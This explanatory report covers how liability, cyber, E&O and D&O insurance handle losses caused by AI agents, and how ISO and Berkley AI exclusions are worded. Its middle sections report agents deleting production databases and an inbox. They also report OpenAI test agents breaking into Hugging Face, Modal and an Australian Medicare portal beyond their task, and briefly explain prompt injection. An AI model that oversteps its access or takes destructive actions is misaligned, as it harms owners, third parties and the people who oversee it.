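# How insurers cover and exclude errors made by AI agents

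## What business insurance covers and how AI came to be left unmentioned

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and acts on it by itself, for example by sending messages, making payments or editing databases. Companies use agents to serve customers, buy goods and run software, and some of the agents' mistakes cost money. Whether an insurer pays for such a mistake still depends mostly on policies that do not mention AI.

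The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?*, a report by the news agency AFP, describes how some insurers were selling policies that explicitly cover AI errors by March 2026, while others were adding clauses that exclude them. The specialist insurer Armilla and the German group Munich Re were among those selling cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and the like) from the standard US business policy.

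### How a liability policy works

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder does to other people. If a customer sues, the insurer pays the defence lawyers and any damages or settlement, up to a maximum called the limit. The policyholder pays the first part of each loss, called the retention. If a firm has a $1 million limit above a $50,000 retention and loses a lawsuit that costs $300,000, the firm pays $50,000 and the insurer pays $250,000. If the lawsuit costs $1.5 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm pays the other $500,000. In many professional and cyber policies, the lawyers' fees count against the limit, so a long case leaves less money for damages. The standard US business policy normally pays those fees in addition to the limit.

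First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burnt warehouse or the sales a shop misses while its computers are down. When an AI agent wipes its owner's database, the loss falls on the owner and nobody outside the company, so a liability policy has no claim to pay.

Every policy also has a trigger, which is the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything, and a list of exclusions, which are kinds of loss the policy does not cover. Two policies with the same limit can therefore be worth very different amounts to the same buyer.

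### Four common policies

The commercial general liability (CGL) policy is the standard US business policy for claims by outsiders. Its Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, for instance when a warehouse robot hurts a visitor. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Usually, neither part pays when a customer has lost money but suffered no injury, damage or defamation.

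An errors and omissions (E&O) policy covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in a professional or technology service. *Insuring the AI age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025) gives the example of an AI trading algorithm that loses clients' money. E&O policies generally leave injury and physical damage to the commercial general liability (CGL) policy.

Cyber policies cover losses from hacking, data breaches and some system failures. The insurer pays the policyholder's costs of investigating a breach and notifying the people affected, and also pays when those people sue. Coverage usually requires a breach or a technical failure, and an agent that gives a customer a wrong answer may cause neither.

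Directors and officers (D&O) insurance protects the people who run a company when shareholders, regulators or others bring claims over their decisions. For example, shareholders might sue a board over a failed AI project. The policy does not pay to repair the AI system.

These are four of the 12 policy types that Lior and Madhok compare. They conclude that most AI risks fall under at least one of the 12, but no single policy covers them all.

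### Who writes, sells and backs the cover

Most US insurers start from ISO's forms when they write a CGL policy, then attach endorsements, which are pages that widen or narrow the coverage. A new ISO endorsement can therefore reach the customers of many insurers, if those insurers choose to use it.

The company that sells a policy is often not the one that pays the claims. A managing general agent designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who carry the risk. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace rather than a single insurer. Groups of investors there form syndicates, which are run by firms called managing agents. A managing agent can authorise an outside firm, called a coverholder, to issue policies in a syndicate's name under a contract that sets out what the firm may accept. Such arrangements allow a start-up with little capital to sell insurance. Two young AI insurance firms,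 Armilla and CoverYourAI, went through Lloyd's programme for new ideas, according to *E/Insuring the AI Age* (Lior, 2025), which draws on interviews with underwriters, brokers and companies using AI.

Reinsurers insure other insurers. They may take a share of one large policy or of everything an insurer sells in a class of business. If a reinsurer declines to share AI losses, the insurer must either bear all of those losses itself or pass the restriction on to its customers. Munich Re is both an insurer and a reinsurer.

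### Silent coverage

Most business policies written before 2025 neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. Insurers call this silent, or non-affirmative, coverage. Affirmative coverage means the policy states that it covers AI losses.

AI goes unmentioned because of how insurers draft policies. A CGL policy names kinds of harm and mostly leaves the cause open. Coverage A covers a customer's injury whether an employee, a ladder or software caused it, unless an exclusion removes that cause. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover for lawsuits likewise usually depends on what the claimant alleges, not on the technology involved. A complaint about defective software tends to go to the E&O insurer, and one about a discriminatory hiring tool to the insurer that covers employment disputes. As AI spread through ordinary work, losses from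 it fell under existing policies because nothing in them "said otherwise" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

For a time, hardly anyone had reason to change this. Lior found that brokers tended to reassure clients that their existing policies were enough, and that companies with cyber insurance saw no pressing need for a separate AI product. Insurers had few AI claims to learn from. AI exclusions were only beginning to appear when Lior wrote, so a company lost little by relying on a policy that didn't mention AI.

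Silent policies are still uncomfortable for insurers, because they may owe money for a risk they never priced. *Silent AI cover*, by Kennedys, a law firm that writes for insurers, warns of significant losses from claims nobody foresaw. The head of North American cyber and E&O at the broker WTW told Lior that unclear wording works in the policyholder's favour, so insurers will be the ones to press for new wording. Policyholders worry instead that a silent policy may not pay, and they cannot be sure until they have made a claim and the insurer has answered it.

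Insurance Business' *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage* quotes Wilson, a specialist who works mainly with technology companies, as saying that cyber and technology policies in that sector still rely on silent AI coverage.

### The precedent of silent cyber

Insurers have had a similar problem with hacking. Property and liability policies written with fires and accidents in mind turned out to cover some losses from cyberattacks, and insurers had charged nothing for that cover. The usual example is the US drug company Merck's lawsuit over NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in June 2017.

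The facts come from the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Attackers broke into the Ukrainian maker of M.E. Doc, an accounting program that Merck and other companies used to send tax data to Ukraine's government. They hid a backdoor in the program's software updates. On 27 June, the NotPetya malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in all. The malware reached at least 64 countries.

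Merck claimed on 26 "all risks" property policies, which are first-party policies that pay for any physical loss or damage they do not exclude. Together they provided $1.75 billion in coverage above a $150 million deductible. Most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. They relied on it because the insurers' consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very probably behind the attack.

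Merck won in the trial court in December 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023, when eight insurers and just under $700 million were still in dispute. The appeal judges applied an ordinary rule of insurance law: the policyholder must show that a loss falls within the policy's basic coverage, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. They found that the insurers had not proved this. The parties settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The whole claim was for $1.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024), but the settlement terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

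Merck is an imperfect example of silent coverage because the company's policies expressly counted the corruption of computer data as physical damage. The insurers had never addressed cyberattacks by states, however, and they tried to apply an exclusion written for armies to one. The trial judge observed that they knew such attacks were becoming more common and yet "did nothing to change the language". An insurer that wants to keep AI losses out of a policy is therefore safer writing a new exclusion than hoping that a court will read an old one broadly.

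By then the industry was already rewriting its policies. In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, told them to draw up plans for reducing their unintended cyber exposure. In July Lloyd's went further and required every policy to either expressly cover cyber losses or exclude them. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) set out the timetable, which started with property damage policies in January 2020 and left liability insurance and reinsurance for later. The order's definition of cyber risk included accidents and lost data as well as attacks.

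Underwriters then needed wording, and Lloyd's Market Association's *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019) supplied a model exclusion and a model endorsement for each of the two markets. Lloyd's (2022) told a US Treasury advisory committee that the last stage ended in July 2021, which was four years after NotPetya. In August 2022 Lloyd's warned underwriters about state-backed cyberattacks outside a conventional war. Such attacks can spread widely enough to threaten insurers as a group, and Insurance Journal (2022) reported that many Lloyd's firms were already excluding them.

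As older policies stopped covering hacking losses, customers bought separate cyber policies. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) puts worldwide cyber premiums at more than $15 billion a year. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law professors Abraham and Sharkey, puts them at $16.6 billion in the United States alone. The figures are hard to reconcile, but by either one, cyber insurance has become a substantial business.

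### Whether AI will follow the same course

Lior and Madhok argue that AI insurance is now where cyber insurance was when policies began to change. Insurers first pay for a new risk by accident, under policies that weren't written to cover it. As claims grow, they exclude the risk from those policies and sell endorsements or separate products to fill the gap. Lior and Madhok expect policies to address AI explicitly "in the near future". They advise companies to read the wording at each renewal and find out which policy would cover each AI system they use. Madhok works for WTW, and WTW's research department supported Lior's longer study, so the argument comes partly from a firm that makes money by arranging insurance.

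Munich Re, which sells AI cover, similarly predicted in a 2024 white paper that a standardised AI insurance market would emerge much as the cyber market did. Abraham and Sharkey expect affirmative AI cover to grow from its present "tiny bits" in the same way.

The people Lior interviewed disagreed about whether AI would get its own insurance policies, as cyber risk did. Many underwriters at technology-minded insurers thought that AI was too different from cyber for the comparison to hold, and that existing policies would suffice with some adjustment. People from the cyber insurance business also saw no need for AI products in the near future. Lior notes that cyber insurers, AI insurers and potential customers have different incentives to create, sell or buy new products, and that their views of the future differ accordingly. Both sides agreed that change would come faster than it had for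 cyber. Even Lior and Madhok do not forecast a permanent separate market for AI insurance. They report that insurers expect to absorb AI risks into mainstream products once they have more data, which did not happen with cyber risks.

The best reason to doubt the parallel with cyber is that AI is harder to separate from everything else a company does. A cyber loss generally begins with an identifiable event, such as a break-in or a ransom demand, which an exclusion can name. Insurance Insider argues that AI output becomes part of the company's own conduct, including the advice it gives, the letters it sends and the people it hires. If a sales letter defames a competitor, the competitor's claim is the same whether an employee wrote the letter alone or with AI. Bill Pieroni, who leads strategy and growth for IT company DXC's insurance software and services business, told Insurance Insider that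 silent AI would be "much more profound than silent cyber" because insurers could isolate cyber.

Early lawsuits lend this some support. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), an opinion article, cites *Valencia v. Invoca*, in which a federal court in California refused to dismiss claims that a company's AI call-analysis tool had in effect eavesdropped on customers. The tool was doing what its buyer had paid for, and nobody had hacked anything. Lauren Finnis of WTW told Lior that excluding AI from existing cover, or adding it, would be "terribly challenging" because AI is so hard to define.

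Insurers can still write AI exclusions, and they have written several. But a broad exclusion can remove cover for much everyday business, while a narrow one leaves room for disputes about whether AI caused the loss. As with cyber insurance, exclusions and new products will probably arrive together, but that precedent is a weaker guide to whether AI cover will end up in separate policies.

### Main events, 2025 to 2026

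- January 2025: The US insurers Hamilton Select and Philadelphia Indemnity are introducing AI exclusions, according to two lawyers whom Lior cites.
- December 2025: Lior and Madhok predict the end of silent AI coverage.
- January 2026: ISO introduces its optional generative AI exclusions for CGL policies.
- March 2026: Armilla and Munich Re are selling AI cover while other insurers add "absolute" AI exclusions, as The Star reports.
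- 25 August 2026: Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force.
- 16 September 2026: The ISO exclusion is on thousands of CGL policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.
- 23 September 2026: The insurer CFC adds AI cover to its intellectual property policy, after a similar move by its rival Beazley, as reported by McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*.
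- 10 November 2026: Cowbell launches a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized US firms, reports Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.
- December 2026: Lyons warns that the new exclusions could lead to a new generation of coverage disputes.

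## How AI agents cause losses and which existing policies would pay

An AI agent can cause losses by giving somebody false information, damaging its owner's systems, making a bad decision within its authority or getting into another company's systems. If no AI exclusion applies, the kind of harm and who suffered it mainly determine which policy pays.

The insurer Chubb's April 2026 guide for buyers, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, matches 20 AI incidents with the policies most likely to cover them. Chubb expects most of them to lead to familiar claims, such as fraud, privacy breaches and negligent advice, but warns that coverage depends on each policy's wording. The first two rows below follow Chubb's list, and the others apply the usual terms of each policy.

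| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A customer relies on a false answer and loses money | Errors and omissions (E&O) | The answer may not count as a professional service |
| A false statement harms an outsider's reputation | Media liability, sometimes commercial general liability (CGL) | Exclusions for some kinds of content and business |
| An agent deletes its owner's data | Cyber | Nobody gained unauthorised access |
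| An agent orders far too much stock | Usually none | The loss is an ordinary trading loss |
| An agent breaks into another company | The victim's cyber policy, perhaps the owner's E&O or cyber policy | The owner's policies may not cover claims by strangers |

Media liability insurance covers claims such as defamation and copyright infringement over material that a company publishes.

### False answers to customers

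The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that involved less than C$1,000. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it gave no reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and didn't get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

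Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

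Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved AI in the present sense. Rivers's reasoning did not depend on whether it did, because he treated a chatbot's answer like any other text on the airline's site.

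Moffatt suffered no injury, property damage or defamation, and nobody had breached the airline's systems, so neither a CGL nor a cyber policy would normally pay. That leaves E&O insurance, which Chubb names as the likely policy when an AI system's wrong instructions cost a customer money. Chubb also warns of disputes over whether an AI-generated error falls within the policy's definition of "professional services". A software firm whose AI support agent gives a client bad technical advice has a fairly clear claim, but an airline's insurer could argue that the airline sells flights and that a remark about refunds is not a professional service.

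Even if its policy wording had covered the error, Air Canada would have paid the full C$812, which is far below the retention on most corporate policies. The insurer's concern is that an agent could repeat the same error. If 10,000 passengers had received the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages would have come to about C$6.5 million. E&O policies often treat claims from one error as a single claim with a single retention, in which case the insurer would pay most of that sum. If the policy treated each passenger's claim separately, every claim would fall below the retention and the insurer would pay nothing.

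### False statements about outsiders

Defamation can cost far more, because one false statement can drive away many customers. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had seen in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. In March 2025 the company sued Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results.

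Wolf River first put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and by June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a blog mostly by law professors, describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the statements were false. According to the post, the case is stronger than some earlier AI libel suits because Wolf River can point to lost business and does not appear to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline to move it, and he did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

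AI Overviews only write answers, so they are not agents in the full sense, but an agent that emails customers can make the same kind of mistake. If a builder's sales agent told customers that a competitor was under investigation for fraud, Coverage B of the builder's CGL policy might pay for the builder's lawyers and any damages. The standard CGL form withholds Coverage B from companies whose business is publishing or internet search, such as Google. These companies need media liability insurance, or an E&O policy that includes it. Insurers have cited both Wolf River's suit and the Air Canada case as reasons to exclude AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

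### Damage to the owner's systems

Companies give coding agents access to live systems so that they can fix and update software. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that during 2025 and 2026 such agents deleted production databases, the live databases on which businesses run, and erased users' home directories, and that a single command was enough to do so. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, a consulting actuary, reports that the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted the email inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

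Suppose an online shop's coding agent deletes the order database. The shop spends $60,000 recovering the data and loses $200,000 in sales while the site is down. Its CGL policy pays nothing, because no outsider has made a claim. A property policy usually requires physical damage, and few policies count corrupted data as damage, although Merck's did.

The shop's cyber policy is the most likely to pay, and it may cover both data recovery and lost income. Some cyber policies pay only after a security breach, and the deletion may not count as one because the agent used a password that the shop had given it. Others also cover "system failure", meaning an unplanned outage without an attacker. This cover could pay for the deletion, though often only after a waiting period of some hours and up to a lower limit. Chubb advises buyers to check whether they have system failure cover and if it extends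 to failures at their vendors.

If the database had belonged to a software company and held its clients' records, the clients could have claimed for their own losses too. The company's E&O insurer would handle those claims, while its cyber insurer would still handle the cost of restoring the database. The company might have to pay a retention under each policy.

The shop may also have difficulty proving its claim, since it must first show that its policy covers the loss. Li observes that reconstructing exactly what OpenClaw had done to Yue's inbox, or why, was not straightforward. A shop that cannot tell whether the agent misread an instruction or obeyed an attacker's hidden command may not know which part of its policy to claim under.

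### Bad decisions within the agent's authority

Suppose a retailer lets an agent spend up to $500,000 a month on stock. The agent misjudges demand and buys $400,000 worth of patio heaters, which the retailer can sell for only $150,000. The supplier has done nothing wrong and expects to be paid. The retailer has lost $250,000, and probably no insurer will pay any of it.

The heaters are undamaged, so the property policy does not apply. The CGL and E&O policies do not apply either, because no outside party has made a claim and no client has been harmed. The agent used the purchasing system as the retailer intended, so the cyber insurer will see no security event. A crime policy covers theft and fraud, and neither occurred. Insurers generally leave the cost of poor trading decisions with the business, whether a person or an AI agent makes them. Otherwise the retailer could keep the profits from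 good orders and pass the losses from bad ones to its insurer.

A small change in the facts can determine whether a policy pays. Chubb's list of incidents includes a finance tool that generates payments to the wrong recipient. A crime or E&O policy might cover the loss, but Chubb notes that many crime policies do not cover pure error. The company would have a stronger claim under a crime policy if a criminal had caused the same loss by tricking the tool with a false invoice.

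Coverage also depends on whose money the agent was handling. If a purchasing consultant's agent had ordered the heaters for a client, the client could sue the consultant for negligence, and the consultant could claim on its E&O policy. Li classes a similar hypothetical case as an E&O loss. In it, an insurance adjuster's agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant.

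### Access to other companies' systems

Until recently, this was the most hypothetical kind of loss. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, reported a security incident. OpenAI said on 21 July that its pre-release models had caused the incident during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

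More victims soon emerged. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the models had also entered a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing platform. Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that the agent had accessed four other public services. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI's agents had been hijacking Hugging Face users' accounts and probing the site for weaknesses since May.

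An Australian government agency was another victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

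OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted any data.

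The reported losses are small or unclear. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), an August Reuters report in Claims Journal, says that agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, but caused no reported damage. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) claims that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. That would have been expensive, but the claim comes from a minor news site and is hard to reconcile with the Reuters account. In Australia, the known costs are for investigating and securing the portal, a government taskforce and a review by several agencies. None of these reports puts a sum on the losses.

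For the victim, insurance works much as it does after any other hack. An outsider entered without permission, so a cyber policy should pay for the investigation, repairs and lost income, subject to its retention. Delay could still jeopardize the claim, because cyber policies usually set conditions on when the policyholder discovers and reports an incident. Services Australia learned of the breach 12 weeks after it happened.

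The agent's owner has more trouble getting coverage. Its E&O policy mainly covers claims over services to clients, and the company whose systems the agent entered may not be a client. The liability part of a cyber policy may cover attacks that spread from the owner's network, but it is usually written for cases where a criminal broke into that network first. The insurer might also cite an exclusion for deliberate or illegal acts. The owner would answer that it never intended the break-in, and the outcome would depend on whose intention the exclusion refers to.

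### Why cyber triggers are hard to apply

Most cyber policies are designed for losses caused by a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes a server offline. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, an agent can cause a loss without such an event, particularly when it uses access its owner deliberately gave it. In the report's example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no conventional hacker, and the agent may have had permission to be in the network at the start.

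The dispute would probably centre on the word "unauthorised". The company could say that it authorised the agent only to repair the network, so anything beyond that was unauthorised access. The insurer could reply that the company gave the agent its credentials and that the policy covers intruders, not a faulty tool. Both readings are reasonable if the policy was written with only people in mind. If the data belongs to customers, the company may have a better argument, because many cyber policies also cover privacy breaches that involve no hacking.

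A company can claim more easily when an outside attacker caused the loss. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them. Chubb's examples of cyber losses include a chatbot that reveals customers' information after such an attack. If the chatbot revealed the same information by mistake, the harm to customers would be the same, but the company might have to claim under a different part of its policy.

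Karthik Ramakrishnan, the head of Armilla, told Reuters that some losses caused by agents will "absolutely" fall within cyber policies. He said the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorised use of credentials. Armilla sells AI insurance and gains if buyers worry about such cases, but his description fits the deleted database and the patio heaters well.

### How cyber insurers have responded

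Cyber insurers have mostly not excluded AI. According to the Reuters report, which draws on analysts and eight executives at major companies, insurers are generally clarifying how their existing wording applies when AI is involved. Ryan Kratz, who runs North American cyber insurance at MSIG USA, said that insurers would need to keep reviewing their policy language as AI learns to carry out attacks by itself. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognise that it is important to offer a product that covers such events. Beazley, a British insurer, said that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it is developing new coverage.

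QBE, an Australian insurer, gave the most specific answer. Serene Davis, its global head of cyber, said that AI is "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". QBE's cyber policies continue to cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That should reassure a company that fears AI-assisted hackers, but it is less helpful to the online shop because its agent's mistake may not be a conventional cyber incident.

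Insurers are discussing narrower exclusions in two areas. Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that one concerns events in which a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations at once. The other concerns an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may class as a non-cyber event. The second exclusion would change little for the patio heaters, because a cyber policy was unlikely to pay for them anyway. It could matter more to the shop with the deleted database. An insurer might argue that the agent had worked as designed but chosen the wrong command, and system failure cover would then not pay.

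### Who owes the money

A liability insurer pays only if the policyholder is legally responsible, so a claim also depends on whom the injured person can sue. Three companies may be involved: the one that deployed the agent, the vendor that sold it and the developer of the underlying model.

Claimants usually pursue the company that deployed the agent. Li writes that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. A claimant must normally still prove the other elements of the claim, as Moffatt did by showing that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

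Vendors can be liable as well. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court accepted that Workday could be directly liable for discrimination alongside the employers, because its system acted as their agent. In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified the case as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants join. These rulings decide only that the claims may go forward.

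The clearest ruling against a developer comes from Germany, where a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google on 28 May 2026 to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews. The summaries had linked the publishers to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and should have the same protection as search engines, which German courts generally hold liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation.

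The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, for reasons set out in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The AI had written and organised the text in its own way and made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The publishers could not sue the source websites, which had never made those claims, so protecting Google would have left the publishers without an adequate remedy. Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that readers could take a self-contained answer at face value.

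This was an interim order, and the court awarded no damages. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the order and must pay 80% of the court costs. It plans to appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). A liability policy might help with the legal fees but would probably not pay fines for disobeying a court.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a comparable claim, the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, which allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this early stage and left the newer questions about AI for later.

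In all these Google cases, the developer also ran the service that made the statements, and OpenAI was running its own agents when they entered other companies' systems. These cases are therefore little evidence of the liability of a developer whose model runs inside another company's product. A customer harmed by a shop's agent will probably sue the shop, because its name is on the website, and the shop will then have to recover what it can from its suppliers.

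### How contracts move the loss

The shop's right to recover depends largely on its contract. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a failure), leaving users with uncompensated losses. Software contracts commonly count lost profits as consequential damages. Many also cap the vendor's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over a year.

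Take the shop that spent $60,000 on data recovery and lost $200,000 in sales. Suppose its contract with the agent's vendor excludes lost sales and caps other damages at the annual fee of $50,000. Even if the vendor was clearly at fault, the shop can recover no more than $50,000 of its $260,000 loss from the vendor. The shop or its cyber insurer must pay the rest.

A disclaimer like this generally binds only the parties to the contract, so Moffatt could sue Air Canada whatever the airline had agreed with its software suppliers. A company can try to limit its liability to its own customers through its terms of sale. Air Canada pointed to its published conditions but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. He did not rule out that such a term could work.

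An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses or claims that another party faces. Some vendors offer indemnities for generative AI. Xu and colleagues cite one that Microsoft introduced in 2023, but it concerns copyright claims, so it would not help a customer whose agent deleted a database. A contract can also require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the customer's use of the agent. A small company that agrees to this may take on a liability that its insurance doesn't cover, because many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder accepted only by contract.

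These terms also limit what insurers can recover. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but it gets no better rights than the policyholder had. If the shop's cyber insurer pays for the deleted database and then sues the vendor, the same $50,000 cap applies.

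## What the AI exclusions say

An AI exclusion can remove cover that a company would otherwise have for its AI agent's mistakes. How much it removes depends mainly on how it defines AI and what connection it requires between the loss and AI. The wording of both varies considerably between insurers.

### The three ISO endorsements

ISO's forms are short. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, fits on one page. PropertyCasualty360, a trade publication, reprints all three:

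- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from Coverage A of the CGL policy, and personal and advertising injury from Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy form for products and completed operations, meaning harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished.

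A CGL policy normally covers products and completed operations, and CG 40 47 excludes AI from that cover too. CG 35 08 is for companies that buy that cover on its own.

Suppose a furniture maker uses AI to write its assembly instructions and advertisements. If a bookcase falls on a customer because the instructions left out a wall bracket, CG 40 47 may exclude the claim, but CG 40 48 does not. If an advertisement falsely accuses a rival of selling dangerous bookcases, either form may exclude the claim.

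All three forms use the same definition of generative AI: a machine-learning model or system, trained on data, that can produce "content or responses". The definition gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples but is not limited to them. Verisk based it on government sources and on definitions from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

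The forms do not limit the exclusions to AI from a particular source. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that the exclusions may apply whether a company built the tool or got it from someone else. The forms also make no exception for AI output that a person has checked.

ISO released a much more detailed assault and battery exclusion for CGL policies at the same time as the AI exclusions. It applies to "actual, alleged or threatened" violence and also to negligence in hiring, training or supervising the attacker, so a customer punched by a bouncer cannot get around the exclusion by suing the bar for poor supervision. The AI forms contain no similar wording. A policyholder could argue that ISO knew how to exclude negligent supervision and chose not to do so for AI. The insurer would answer that an injury can arise out of both AI and poor supervision,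 and that the AI forms' general phrase is enough to exclude it.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a US insurance group separate from Berkshire Hathaway, has written a far longer exclusion, form PC 51380, which it calls "absolute". *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a National Law Review article by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reprints the text and reports that Berkley intends the form for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies. Fiduciary liability insurance protects the people who run employee benefit plans, such as pensions. Lathrop GPM says insurers are also adding absolute AI exclusions to employment practices policies, which cover claims such as discrimination.

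Berkley's form bars payment for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of the following:

- the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity"
- the company's statements about AI, including its plans for using AI and its assessments of the threat from AI
- actual or alleged violations of laws on AI
- demands or legal requirements that the company investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks

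One of the six examples that follow the first item is promises made by a chatbot. If an airline in Air Canada's position had this exclusion on its E&O policy, the insurer would not need to argue about whether an answer on refunds is a professional service. Another is any product or service that incorporates AI, which for many software companies is everything they sell.

The exclusion can also affect a company that uses no AI, because one of the six examples is a failure to recognise content that somebody else made with AI. Suppose a finance manager pays a fraudster after a video call with an AI-generated fake of the chief executive, and shareholders sue the directors over the lost money. The D&O insurer could refuse to pay because the fraudster used AI.

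The word "alleged" also helps the insurer. If a rejected job applicant claims that an employer's software used AI to discriminate, the exclusion could apply even if the software contained no AI.

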